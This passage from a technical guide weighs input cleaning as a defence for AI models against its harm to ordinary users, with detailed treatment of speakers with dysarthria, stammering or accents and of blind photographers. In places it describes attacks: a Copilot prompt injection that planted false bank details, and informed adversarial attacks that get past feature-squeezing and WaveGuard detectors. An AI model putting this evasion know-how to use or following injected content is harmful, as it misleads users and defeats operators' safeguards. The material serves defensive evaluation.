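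Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. They sent each photo whole, and then again as an overview with four or nine overlapping pieces cut from the original. The pieces raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for two Claude and two Gemini models. Only part of this gain came from avoiding the detail lost when a whole photo is shrunk. The pieces still added 5.3 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 12.2 for the smaller Haiku 5.5 on photos that Claude had received whole at full size, perhaps because the object fills more of each picture. An operator who adopts this method should shrink the overview with area averaging to protect it from scaling attacks.

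### Documents, charts and medical images

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models on three versions of the same 1,475 pages. One version is clean, one has simulated damage such as compression, uneven lighting or photocopying, and one went through a real camera, copier or messaging app. The average score, out of 100, fell by 3.34 points with simulated damage and 11.61 with real damage. General vision-language models lost less than multi-stage systems built for documents.

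These figures mix many kinds of damage, so they do not isolate the effect of any cleaning step, but they show that a user's photo may have lost much of its legibility before cleaning starts. Individual errors can be serious and hard to predict. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a growth figure of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit business dashboard, although it read both the undamaged and the photographed version correctly. GLM-OCR changed a total of $426,370 to $420,370 on an undamaged page. An operator who tested only cleaned pages would have wrongly attributed such an error to the cleaning.

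The loss also depends on how a system reads its documents. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes an experiment that turned digital documents into grey JPEG images at 72 dots per inch, with a stamp across each page. When Tesseract read the pages, the score for answers to questions about them fell from 0.825 to 0.244. When a vision-language model read them, the combined score for answers and supporting evidence fell less, from 0.825 to 0.756. Tesseract garbled more words in real scans than in the simulated ones. Common words such as "the" made up 35% of the text in the digital originals, 24% in the simulated scans and 15% in the real ones. Testing on artificially damaged files can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

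Some tasks hardly need the lost detail. *PaperScorer* (2026) predicts from page images whether a conference will accept a research paper. With ten pages packed into one image, the share of text that the underlying model could recover fell from about 80% to 30%, but prediction accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%. Layout and figures survive such shrinking better than words do. A service that extracts invoice totals would lose far more accuracy if its images were shrunk the same way.

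Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested JPEG compression and blur with questions about the font, size, style and colour of printed text. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model on undamaged images, lost 10.2 points with compression and 17.3 with blur, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B was the most stable. Recognising a typeface depends more on fine detail than reading does, so these losses probably overstate the effect on ordinary reading. Fu and colleagues measured large losses from diffusion purification on questions about text, but they tested older models, including LLaVA-1.5, and a current model might lose more or less.

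*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on medical images with 18 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and lower resolution. Average accuracy fell by 3.0 points to 36.6%. Most models were more accurate with mild damage than with severe damage, which reduced accuracy sharply. The study also measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. Confidence stayed high while accuracy fell, so asking a model again is a poor way to check whether cleaning has removed something important.

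Radiologists had chosen a level of damage that still allowed a diagnosis, and Liu and colleagues removed questions when the features needed to answer them had disappeared. A cleaning step may not preserve those features, so the loss could be larger than three points.

Image processing can help when it corrects a specific fault. In *DocPTBench* (2025), photographing English pages raised the error score of Dolphin, a document-reading model, from 20.5 to 57.5. Software that flattened the curved pages in the photographs lowered the score to 27.3.

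### Running a paired test

An operator can measure the loss by giving the same inputs to the same model with and without cleaning.

1. Collect real inputs with known right answers. Include noisy recordings, poor scans and dark photos in roughly the proportions in which users send them, and save each file as the server receives it. Chondhekar and colleagues note that operating systems often suppress noise by default, so a denoiser on the server may be the second one.

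2. Run every input with and without cleaning, keeping the model version, prompt and settings the same. Then repeat the uncleaned run to see how many answers change by chance. When Vohra and Xu sent some images twice, 84 to 100% of the repeated readings matched, depending on the model and setting.

3. Sort the answers into four groups: right both times, wrong both times, newly wrong and newly right. The net loss is the number newly wrong minus the number newly right, divided by the number of inputs. Report both numbers, because a net loss of zero can mean that cleaning changed nothing or that it broke 200 answers and repaired another 200.

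4. Put the task errors next to any signal-quality score. For speech, list wrong, missing and added words separately, and count errors in names, doses and amounts on their own. Losing the "no" in "no allergies" adds just one error to the total.

5. Read a sample of the newly wrong answers. A cleaning step that mainly damages dates needs a different remedy from one that mainly damages photos taken at night.

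A transcript can be partly right, so the operator should compare the number of word errors in each recording before and after cleaning. Bootstrapping then gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in word error rate. The software draws recordings at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the change in error rate for that set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. The software has to draw whole recordings rather than individual words because errors within one recording tend to have a common cause.

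### How many inputs are enough

Suppose cleaning turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net loss of one percentage point. With b and c as these two shares, the number of paired inputs needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (b + c) / (b − c)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size if it exists. This gives:

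n = 7.84 · 0.05 / 0.01² = 3,920

The operator therefore needs about 3,900 inputs, each run with and without cleaning. If each condition used different inputs, it would need about 14,700 per condition, assuming accuracy is 90% without cleaning and 89% with it. The number is higher because differences in difficulty between the two groups add to the uncertainty.

With 3,900 pairs, 117 answers are expected to be newly wrong and 78 newly right. The net loss is 39 answers, or 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. An operator who has promised to keep the loss below one point can't claim success on this evidence, because the upper end of the interval is well above that limit.

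Larger losses are much easier to detect. If 6% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% change from wrong to right, about 220 pairs are enough. A test with 500 pairs in which 5% of answers change can reliably detect only a net loss of about 2.8 points or more, so finding no significant difference in such a test is weak evidence that cleaning is harmless. Answers that change by chance also count towards b and c and increase the number of inputs needed. Comparing groups of users requires more inputs too, because each group needs a large enough sample.

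### Wrong answers, refusals, inventions and delay

A single accuracy figure can count rejected photos as wrong answers, though the two affect users differently. GPT-6.1 Sol answered only 50.7% of Vohra and Xu's questions correctly when they sent whole photos. OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the 601 photos for being too large, and on the rest the model was right 79.0% of the time. A rejected photo wastes the user's time but doesn't mislead anyone. Cleaning that enlarges images can cause such rejections.

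Vohra and Xu studied how models respond to lost detail by looking at questions that a model answered correctly with the pieces but incorrectly with the whole photo. The models could choose "The image does not show enough detail to tell" and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Said it could not tell | Wrong, confidence 70 or more | Wrong, lower confidence |
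|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 43% | 0% |

The same loss of detail is more dangerous with the Gemini models because their wrong answers contain no warning that the user should check them. With the Claude models, an operator could ask for a better photo when the model reports low confidence or replies "cannot tell". These figures apply to one prompt and one low reasoning setting, and stated confidence may mean different things for different models.

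Evaluators should count invented content separately. It can come from the model or from a generative cleaning step, and someone has to compare the cleaned file with the original to tell which. The test set should also include inputs with nothing to find, such as silent recordings, blank pages and questions about objects that are not in the picture. Any words or objects the model reports for these inputs are invented, and comparing results with and without cleaning shows whether cleaning produces more of them.

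Delay makes a system worse for users even when every answer is right. The operator should time the whole pipeline under normal load and report the slowest 5% of requests as well as the typical one. Running time alone can understate the delay. Shen and colleagues' network needs little computation, but it calculates the mixing weight from the complete recording, so live captions could not start until the speaker had finished.

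## Finding out which users lose most

Suppose a cleaning step lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for 2% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. Average accuracy falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, which many operators would accept and a test of ordinary size could easily miss. But if the service was right 90% of the time for those users before, their error rate triples from 10% to 30%.

*Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* tested three denoisers on recordings of sentences read aloud, which Whisper then transcribed. For speakers with dysarthria, the share of wrong, missing and added characters rose from 22.7% without a denoiser to between 38.2% and 40.9% with one. For other speakers, it rose from 1.3% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. If 2% of a service's users had dysarthria, the least harmful denoiser would raise the average error rate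 by about 0.4 percentage points.

### Impaired speech

Denoising did help the unmodified Whisper transcribe single words of dysarthric speech. The simplest denoiser, Noisereduce, lowered the character error rate from 85.6% to 77.2% on one set of words and from 165.2% to 104.5% on another. The researchers suggest that denoising makes weak sounds easier to pick out, and that this matters less in a sentence, where Whisper can use the context. Even with denoising, the error rates on single words were too high for the transcripts to be useful.

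Even after Whisper was trained further on the same kind of speech, denoising raised the error rate for people with the most severe dysarthria from 30.0% to between 31.3% and 38.4%. For people with mild dysarthria, the error rate was 5.9% without denoising and between 5.3% and 6.4% with it, so an average over all dysarthric speakers also hides who loses most. Listeners generally rated the denoised words as better quality, so a listening test would not have revealed the problem. The sentences came from only eight speakers with dysarthria, so the exact figures are uncertain.

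The cause of the loss is less certain. A denoiser trained on typical voices may treat a weak consonant as noise, or replace it with a sound a typical speaker would make. The study suggests explanations like these but does not test them.

### Stammering

A person who stammers may get stuck on a word and make no sound for a while, which is called a silent block. Software that detects silence can mistake a block for the end of a sentence.

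*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an Apple end-of-speech detector, which decides when a voice assistant stops listening, on people who stammer. At a setting that cut off 3% of requests from the general population, the detector cut off 23.8% of requests from 41 people with a moderate or severe stammer. For seven of them, it cut off more than half. People who had more blocks were cut off more often. A setting that waited longer reduced the rate to 4.9%, but raised the typical wait after a request from 0.45 to 1.67 seconds. Silence trimmers rely on similar cues, although the detector itself is not a cleaning step.

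In *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) passed 8,000 podcast clips through denoising, loudness normalisation, Opus compression and silence removal, then ran stammering-detection software on them. The software's F1 score for blocks, which combines the share of blocks it finds with the share of its detections that are right, fell from 0.638 to 0.465. Denoising alone lowered the score by 10.6 points, and Opus alone by at most 2.7. Silence removal alone lowered it by 12.0 points, while deleting the same amount of sound at random lowered it by only 1.1.

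Much of this loss came from an alarm threshold that no longer suited the audio. Adjusting the threshold raised the F1 score for blocks to 0.630 and removed most of the difference between deleting silence and deleting at random. But some information was permanently lost. The chance that the software ranked a clip with a block above a clip without one fell from 72.4% to 62.0%, and retraining raised it only to 63.3%.

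These results are about detecting stammering, as a speech therapy app might, and may not apply to transcription. In Lea and colleagues' recordings, the word error rate rose with repeated sounds and words but had no clear link with blocks. Removing a silent block from a complete recording may therefore do little harm to a transcript, but ending the recording at the block loses the rest of the sentence.

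### Accents

In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) passed speech through seven neural codecs before transcribing it with Whisper large-v3. On 49 recorded conversations in African-accented English, the word error rate was 17.3% without a codec, 28.3% with the best codec setting and 76.2% with the worst. EnCodec at 3 to 12 kbit/s, which stopped every attack in Sadasivan and colleagues' small test, gave error rates of 30.3 to 37.3%. One version of another codec, WavTokenizer, ranked first on an automatic score of speech quality but had an error rate of 68.5%.

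The study does not compare these speakers with people who have other accents, so it cannot separate the effect of accent from that of informal conversation. It also gives conflicting error rates for the codec DAC at 8 kbit/s, 29.7% in one table and 21.2% in another, although both cover 49 recordings from the same collection. In the second test, training the codec further on about 35 hours of African-accented speech reduced the rate to 17.8%, close to the rate without compression. An operator who trains the codec further has to repeat the adaptive attack, as with mixing the original recording back in.

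*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared accents using nine speech recognisers and recordings with four kinds of damage. One kind came from adding noise, which some operators also do to clean audio. Of the nine, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest gap between accents on undamaged recordings. With noise 10 dB quieter than the speech, its word error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones.

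When the researchers added a silent gap a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest Whisper version they tested made about four times as many errors on African accents but hardly any more on Canadian ones. They attribute this to Whisper transcribing words that nobody said. A silence trimmer that replaces quiet passages with digital silence instead of cutting them out might cause similar errors, but none of these studies tested this.

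### Women's and men's voices

Rai, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *DENOASR*, tested whether denoising changes the gap between women's and men's word error rates. They ran NVIDIA's NeMo and a small version of Whisper on a mixture of recordings from four collections. Their denoising methods included two neural denoisers, DEMUCS and MetricGAN+, and a filter that removes sound below 300 Hz.

| Denoising | Whisper: error rate / gap | NeMo: error rate / gap |
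|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58% / 2.28 points | 12.22% / 2.68 points |
| MetricGAN+ | 13.26% / 2.30 | 14.38% / 3.88 |
| Spectral gating | 14.20% / 2.10 | 12.86% / 2.84 |
| Filter | 10.76% / 1.81 | 12.14% / 2.38 |
| DEMUCS | 10.21% / 1.74 | 13.54% / 2.69 |
| Filter, then DEMUCS | 11.30% / 1.90 | 12.47% / 3.05 |
| DEMUCS, then filter | 10.32% / 1.71 | 11.98% / 2.28 |

The study's results are mixed, although later papers cite it as showing that denoising adds bias. MetricGAN+, which also did badly in Chondhekar and colleagues' medical test, widened the gap on NeMo from 2.68 to 3.88 points. DEMUCS followed by the filter narrowed it to 2.28, but the filter followed by DEMUCS widened it to 3.05. An operator therefore has to test the exact sequence of tools it plans to use.

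Rai and colleagues then tried selective denoising, which cleans only the recordings that seem hard to understand. Their software scores each recording by comparing its estimated speech energy with its estimated noise energy, and denoises it if the score is below a threshold. Using a sample with correct transcripts, they chose the threshold that narrowed the gap most while preserving accuracy.

The gap narrowed in all eight combinations of recogniser and collection. For NeMo on TED talks, it fell from 1.13 to 0.26 points with no change in the error rate. In the other seven, the overall error rate rose slightly. On speeches from the European Parliament, NeMo's gap fell from 0.08 points to zero, but its error rate rose from 2.71% to 3.33%, too large an increase for so small a gain.

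The gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' median error rates, so it does not show which group does worse, or whether the gap closed because one group lost accuracy. A median also barely reflects the worst results, so a denoiser that ruined 2% of women's recordings would hardly change it. One of the four collections is 94.2% male, the recognisers are old, and the paper gives no margins of error for the gaps. The main tests cover only gender. In a smaller test of other groups, selective denoising widened NeMo's gap between speakers from different regions of India from 1.17 to 1.20 points.

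### What researchers have measured and what is only likely

| Speakers | What cleaning could remove | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with dysarthria | Weak sounds that a denoiser treats as noise | Loss measured on sentences; cause inferred |
| People who stammer | Silent blocks, or everything after a block | Cut-offs and weaker detection of blocks measured; effect of trimming on transcripts inferred |
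| People with accents the recogniser handles poorly | Small differences between sounds that noise covers or a codec rounds away | Unequal loss measured for added noise, but not for codecs; cause inferred |
| People with quiet voices | Speech below the level of a noise gate or rounding step | Inferred from how these steps work |
| Older people | Breathy or unsteady sounds that resemble noise | Inferred |
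| People with poor microphones | Faint high frequencies that the microphone has already weakened | Inferred |

The effect of age is particularly uncertain. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) report in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that studies disagree on whether recognisers understand older adults better or worse than younger ones, even when the audio hasn't been cleaned.

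### Blind people's photographs

Blind people cannot check a photo by looking at it, so theirs are often blurred, badly framed or rotated. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos of packaged products from VizWiz, a data set of pictures taken by blind people. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety. GPT-4.1 did best, with 98% correct on photos without quality problems and 75% on the others. Its accuracy, as calculated from their statistical model, was 79% for photos that were only blurred, 83% for those only badly framed, 89% for those only rotated, and 57% for those both blurred and rotated.

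Garg and colleagues did not test cleaning, so I am inferring the harms it could cause. Smoothing or purification could make a blurred label unreadable. Cropping could remove the only visible part of a brand name. Reducing the number of brightness levels could make the print in a dark photo blend into its background.

These users also find it harder to catch mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants noticed only about half of a recogniser's errors, so an operator cannot rely on them to report errors that cleaning causes.

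Re-rendering discards the scene, so it cannot help someone who photographs a street to ask whether the pavement is clear. Even recognising a product can take more than the text on its label. In one badly framed photo, two models recognised a packet of Tide Pods, while a third picked out only the letter "e", a coloured circle and the word "detergent". A text recogniser would probably have passed on even less.

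Purification could especially harm unusual pictures. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) warns that diffusion models tend to produce images like those they were trained on, and that clean accuracy alone can miss the resulting harm. A photo of a tilted, half-visible tin may therefore come out looking more like an ordinary product photo, with the wrong details.

### Pictures of people

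Compression can also change people's appearance, which matters if a service identifies people or describes them to a blind user. Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022) found in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?* that JPEG compression harmed face recognition more for some groups, including people with darker skin, by up to 34.55%. JPEG software often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Keeping the full colour resolution lowered the rate of false matches by up to 15.95%, so operators who process faces should test that setting.

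Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Gone With the Bits*, tested nine neural image codecs on faces. At very low bitrates, the codecs made African people's skin look lighter, while other groups changed less. Scores on two standard measures of image distortion were almost identical across groups, so they did not reveal this bias. Training on a racially balanced set of faces reduced the bias in some cases but did not remove it. Part of the measured effect came from the software used to classify skin type, but human annotators confirmed that some faces had changed.

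### Handwriting and scripts with small marks

Converting a page to black and white can erase pencil marks, and a purifier may turn an unusual letter into a more common one. These likely losses are inferred from how the cleaning works rather than from direct tests.

Shrinking or smoothing an image can remove accents and other diacritics while leaving the letters readable, because a mark may be only two pixels high on a letter eight pixels tall. In Vietnamese, losing the accent can turn "má", which can mean "mother", into "ma", which means "ghost". A test in English would not reveal this kind of error. Text filters also cause it when they delete diacritics to stop an attack. Filters that remove invisible characters can damage Persian spelling, which uses one of them to keep certain letters from joining.

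Re-rendering works worse for languages whose text is recognised less accurately. In the earlier account-number example, a recogniser that misread 1% of characters got about 90% of ten-digit numbers right. If it misread 5% of characters in another script, it would get only about 60% of ten-character words right (0.95¹⁰).

### A procedure for testing groups

1. Choose the groups, tasks and definition of success with the people affected. Garg and colleagues, who are all sighted, first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about what they use AI for and which errors they meet. That is why their test required the brand and variety. A test that accepted "can of food" would have missed many of the errors.

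2. Test the whole service with the equipment people use, such as screen readers, hold-to-talk buttons and devices that speak typed words aloud. A screen reader's voice may get into a recording, and a filter for faked voices may reject a speech device.

3. Calculate each person's loss with and without cleaning, then average over people. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging by speaker because recordings from the same person are not independent, and someone with 500 recordings would otherwise outweigh someone with five.

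4. Recruit enough people. To compare two groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

   n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the loss from person to person, and δ is the smallest difference between groups that the test should detect. If σ is 5 points and δ is 3, each group needs about 44 people. Extra recordings make each person's figure more precise but cannot replace extra people.

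5. Look for other differences between the groups. Herron and colleagues describe a data set in which men had twice the word error rate of women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American. Where numbers allow, check combinations such as older women with a regional accent. If one group recorded at home and another in a studio, the test may be measuring the rooms.

6. Keep the extreme results. Herron and colleagues suggest that researchers may exclude unusual speakers from small groups to get a better picture of the typical member. That is the wrong choice for an operator looking for harm, because someone who loses 60 points may be exactly the user the average hides. List the largest individual losses separately.

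7. Report error rates for each group before and after cleaning, as well as the gap between groups. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, blanking out 30% of the audio narrowed the relative gap between ethnic groups for all nine recognisers, because every group did badly. A gap can also look large when everyone does comparatively well. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had error rates of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers, but no other recogniser in the study had a lower rate for Black speakers.

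8. Set a maximum loss for every group before the test, and compare it with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose the limit is 2 points, the measured loss is 1 point and σ is 5. With 44 people, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the result does not show that the cleaning meets the limit. With 100 people, it runs from about 0.02 to 1.98, which does.

Some groups will be too small for a useful interval, which doesn't show that cleaning is safe for them. The operator can still investigate individual failures in these groups and offer another way to use the service, such as typing instead of speaking.

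### Accessibility law

Accessibility laws cover some of these services, depending on the country and type of service. The laws below set no maximum error rate for any group and do not mention input cleaning, so applying them to it requires interpretation.

The EU's European Accessibility Act (Directive 2019/882) has applied since 28 June 2025 to certain consumer products and services, including banking, online shopping, electronic communications and e-books. Providers of these services must make their websites and apps perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Covered products that use speech must offer an alternative to it. Very small service providers are exempt, and others can claim an exception if a requirement would be a disproportionate burden. The Act does not list AI assistants as a separate category, but an assistant built into a bank's app could fall under the banking rules.

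In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. It also restricts practices that apply to everyone but disadvantage people of a particular race, sex or age, or people with a particular disability. The provider must show that such a practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Security could well be a legitimate aim, so a dispute over cleaning might depend on whether a less harmful method would have worked. Measured losses for each group would be relevant evidence.

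Regulations under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act require US state and local governments to communicate with disabled people as effectively as with others. A city's voice line that cut off people who stammer could fail to meet this requirement. Title III requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications for disabled customers, but courts disagree on whether it covers businesses that operate only online.

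## Running it: clean everything, clean some inputs, or use the change as an alarm

An operator can clean every input, or only those that come from untrusted sources or that a detector flags. The system can also run the model on both the original and the cleaned version, and raise an alarm if the two outputs differ too much.

| Arrangement | Protection | Harm to ordinary users | Delay | New weaknesses |
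|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean every input | The same for every input | Everyone bears the loss of accuracy | Cleaning time on every request | Attacks prepared for the cleaning step |
| Clean inputs from untrusted sources | None for files from trusted sources | Falls on people whose files count as untrusted | Cleaning time on some requests | Hostile files that arrive by a trusted route |
| Clean inputs that a detector flags | None against attacks that the detector misses | Falls on people with false alarms | The detector on every request, cleaning on a few | Attacks that look ordinary to the detector; floods of inputs that trigger the slow steps |
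| Compare outputs before and after cleaning | Only against attacks that cleaning disrupts | False alarms; everyone else gets an answer based on the original | At least two model runs, which can be parallel | Attacks that cause the same wrong output both times |

### Cleaning only some inputs

A bank's app might clean images from emails and web pages but leave photos taken in the app unchanged. This can reduce third-party prompt injections, but it does nothing to stop jailbreaks sent by users the app trusts.

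Systems can also lose track of where a file came from. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry describes a 2024 exercise by the security firm Zenity against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The researchers sent an email containing false bank details, and Copilot stored it with the material it searches. When a user asked for a company's bank details, Copilot presented the false ones as a search result. This attack used text, but a hostile picture could enter the same way. The operator therefore has to record the source of each file and keep that record with every copy and extract.

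Using a detector spares most people the effects of cleaning, as selective denoising does for clear recordings. But an adversarial input that gets past the detector is not cleaned.

### How the alarm works

The alarm relies on fine perturbations being fragile. Mild cleaning should barely change the model's output for an ordinary input, but it often changes the output for an attacked one. With f as the model, g as the cleaning step and D as a distance between outputs, the system calculates a score and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold t:

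s(x) = D( f(x), f(g(x)) ) > t

A classifier outputs a probability for every class. The usual distance adds up the differences between the two lists of probabilities, p and q:

D(p, q) = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance runs from 0 for identical lists to 2 for complete disagreement. For the attacked agama photograph, JPEG compression raised "agama" from almost 0 to 0.96 and lowered "rock crab" from 0.93 to at most 0.04, so the distance was at least 1.85.

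For speech, D can be the character error rate between the two transcripts, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. For written answers, D can be the distance between the two answers' embeddings. A model that words its answers differently each time will cause false alarms, so the operator should switch off random sampling if possible.

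The operator sets the threshold by running a large set of ordinary inputs through both paths and picking the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. This requires no attacked examples. With 10,000 ordinary inputs, the estimated false-alarm rate is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

An alarm can use harsher cleaning than users would accept in front of the model, because the cleaned output only has to be different, not correct. But it can't detect anything that survives cleaning, such as a readable instruction on a poster. MITRE records an incident in which phishing sites used hand-altered brand logos to get past the part of a commercial detector that looks for brand impersonation, although other parts still flagged the sites. Mild cleaning would probably have left these logos much as they were.

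### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced the idea for images in *Feature Squeezing*. They combined colour reduction, a median filter and non-local means, which averages similar patches from different parts of a picture. The score was the largest distance any of these steps caused. They set the threshold on half of their ordinary images, allowing at most 5% false alarms, and tested it on the other half.

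| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| Tiny photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The digits test used only colour reduction and the median filter. On ImageNet, the false-alarm rate on new images was well above the 5% target, so an operator should check the threshold on inputs not used to set it.

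The thresholds also show how much each cleaning step disturbs ordinary images. Reducing images of digits to pure black and white hardly changes the classifier's output, so a threshold of 0.0005 was enough. The same step on colour photographs needed a threshold of 1.9997, almost the maximum, and detected only 1.3% of attacks.

The detector did worst against one of the oldest and crudest attacks, catching 21% of the images that successfully fooled the classifier on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes than their cleaning steps can undo.

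An informed attacker has to make the model give the wrong answer while keeping the score below the threshold. Xu and colleagues tested such an attack, designed by Warren He and colleagues, only on images of digits. When any wrong answer counted and the changes had no limit, it succeeded on 68% of images, though many of the altered images looked suspicious or unrecognisable. It succeeded on 1% when each pixel could change by at most 30% of the brightness range.

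Randomly varying the black-and-white cutoff reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for three different cutoffs raised it to 46.5%.

These results do not carry over to photographs. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks at stronger settings easily got past the combined detector with minimal visible distortion. This is probably because a stronger attack raises the model's confidence in the wrong answer so much that cleaning no longer changes it, and the outputs with and without cleaning then agree.

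### WaveGuard

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to speech recognition. Two of its five transformations rebuild the recording from a compact description of speech. Mel inversion keeps only the strength of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly the way people hear pitch, and estimates a new waveform from them. Linear predictive coding models the vocal tract, as Speex does, but replaces the buzz of the vocal cords with random noise.

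The tests used 100 recordings and four kinds of attack. In the table, accuracy is the share of attacked and ordinary recordings that the detector classified correctly, so 50% is no better than guessing. The informed attacker knew the transformation and could change each sample by up to 500 units on the 16-bit scale. The last column gives the average peak change in the test where the detector did no better than guessing.

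| Transformation | Accuracy, uninformed attacks | Accuracy, informed attack | Peak change when accuracy was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 88–100% | 50% | 342 |
| Quantisation | 88–99% | 50% | 215 |
| Filtering | 86–100% | 50% | 92 |
| Mel inversion | 92–100% | 95.5% | 2,461 |
| Linear predictive coding | 83–100% | 86% | 2,167 |

Attacking the recogniser with no detector took a peak change of 81 units, so the filters gave almost no protection against an informed attacker. Beating the two speech-based methods took changes about 27 to 30 times as large, only 15 to 17 dB quieter than the speech. As with the psychoacoustic filter, forcing an attacker to make larger changes helps most when someone is listening.

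The 95.5% for mel inversion probably overstates the protection. Only 34% of the attacked clips in that test produced the attacker's exact phrase without the transformation, so the figure also counts detections of failed attacks. A better search might have found more attacks that succeeded.

Each recording needs two transcriptions. If these run in parallel, the added delay is roughly the time the transformation takes. Mel inversion took 0.57 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds for the recogniser on the same type of processor. Hussain and colleagues recommend mel inversion for services that deal with the public because it detected the most informed attacks at very low false-alarm rates.

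### Versions for newer models

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, adapted the alarm for vision-language models, using the slow steps only for suspicious images:

1. The software makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, masking pixels, blurring or compressing it. If the image encoder's embeddings of the copies are similar enough to that of the original, the model answers from the original as usual.
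2. Otherwise, the model describes the original and all ten copies. If the descriptions agree, the system uses the one of the original.
3. If they disagree, a larger language model writes a new description from the details that most of them share, without seeing the image.

Across three models and three attacks, the system detected 91.2 to 99.9% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 4.0 to 7.0% of ordinary ones. Descriptions of ordinary images stayed as close to human captions as before.

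An image that passed the first check took 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without the defence, while one that went through every step took 22.9 seconds. If 5% of ordinary images go through every step, the average is about 3 seconds, but one person in 20 waits more than 20 seconds. Someone could also overload the service by sending many images that trigger every step.

None of the three attacks was designed to withstand the full mixture of transformations, though one was designed to withstand cropping. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops against that attack, the captions were no better than with no defence. The full mixture restored most of the captions' quality, but an attacker could design an attack to withstand the mixture too.

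The model can also make the same error on several copies. In one noisy picture of two motorcycles, it saw a third in most of the copies, and the final description included it. The final description will probably also leave out fine detail, such as a serial number that is readable in only three of the eleven versions.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use stability under weak transformations as one of several signals. Their detector also measures how strongly an image matches a set of general text prompts. They describe the result as a useful complement to other evidence, which is sensible because informed attackers may be able to avoid the alarm.

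Less evidence supports using the method with audio-language models. In the 2026 test by Chen and colleagues, four detectors based on simple distortions did little better than guessing. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls defences in this field "nascent".

*AEGIS* (2026) uses signals inside the model instead of comparing outputs. It finds that a model can recognise a spoken request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, so it uses the model's internal risk signal to trigger a safety intervention. An operator who rents a model usually cannot access such signals.

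Other safeguards for these models can also inconvenience ordinary users. Feng and colleagues tested a defensive prompt and a separate guard on ten audio-language models. One measure, apparently the rate at which harmless requests were refused, rose from 17.1% to 46.1% with the prompt and to 30.7% with the guard.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs:

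real alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

With feature squeezing's results on ImageNet, there would be about 83,000 false alarms and 86 real ones, so more than 99% of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one ordinary input in 11,000. A small test cannot demonstrate such a low rate, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary recordings could still have a true rate as high as 3%.

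What the system should do after an alarm depends on these numbers:

- Blocking the input turns away 111 ordinary users for every attack it stops. That is hard to justify unless a successful attack would be very harmful and users have another way to get help.
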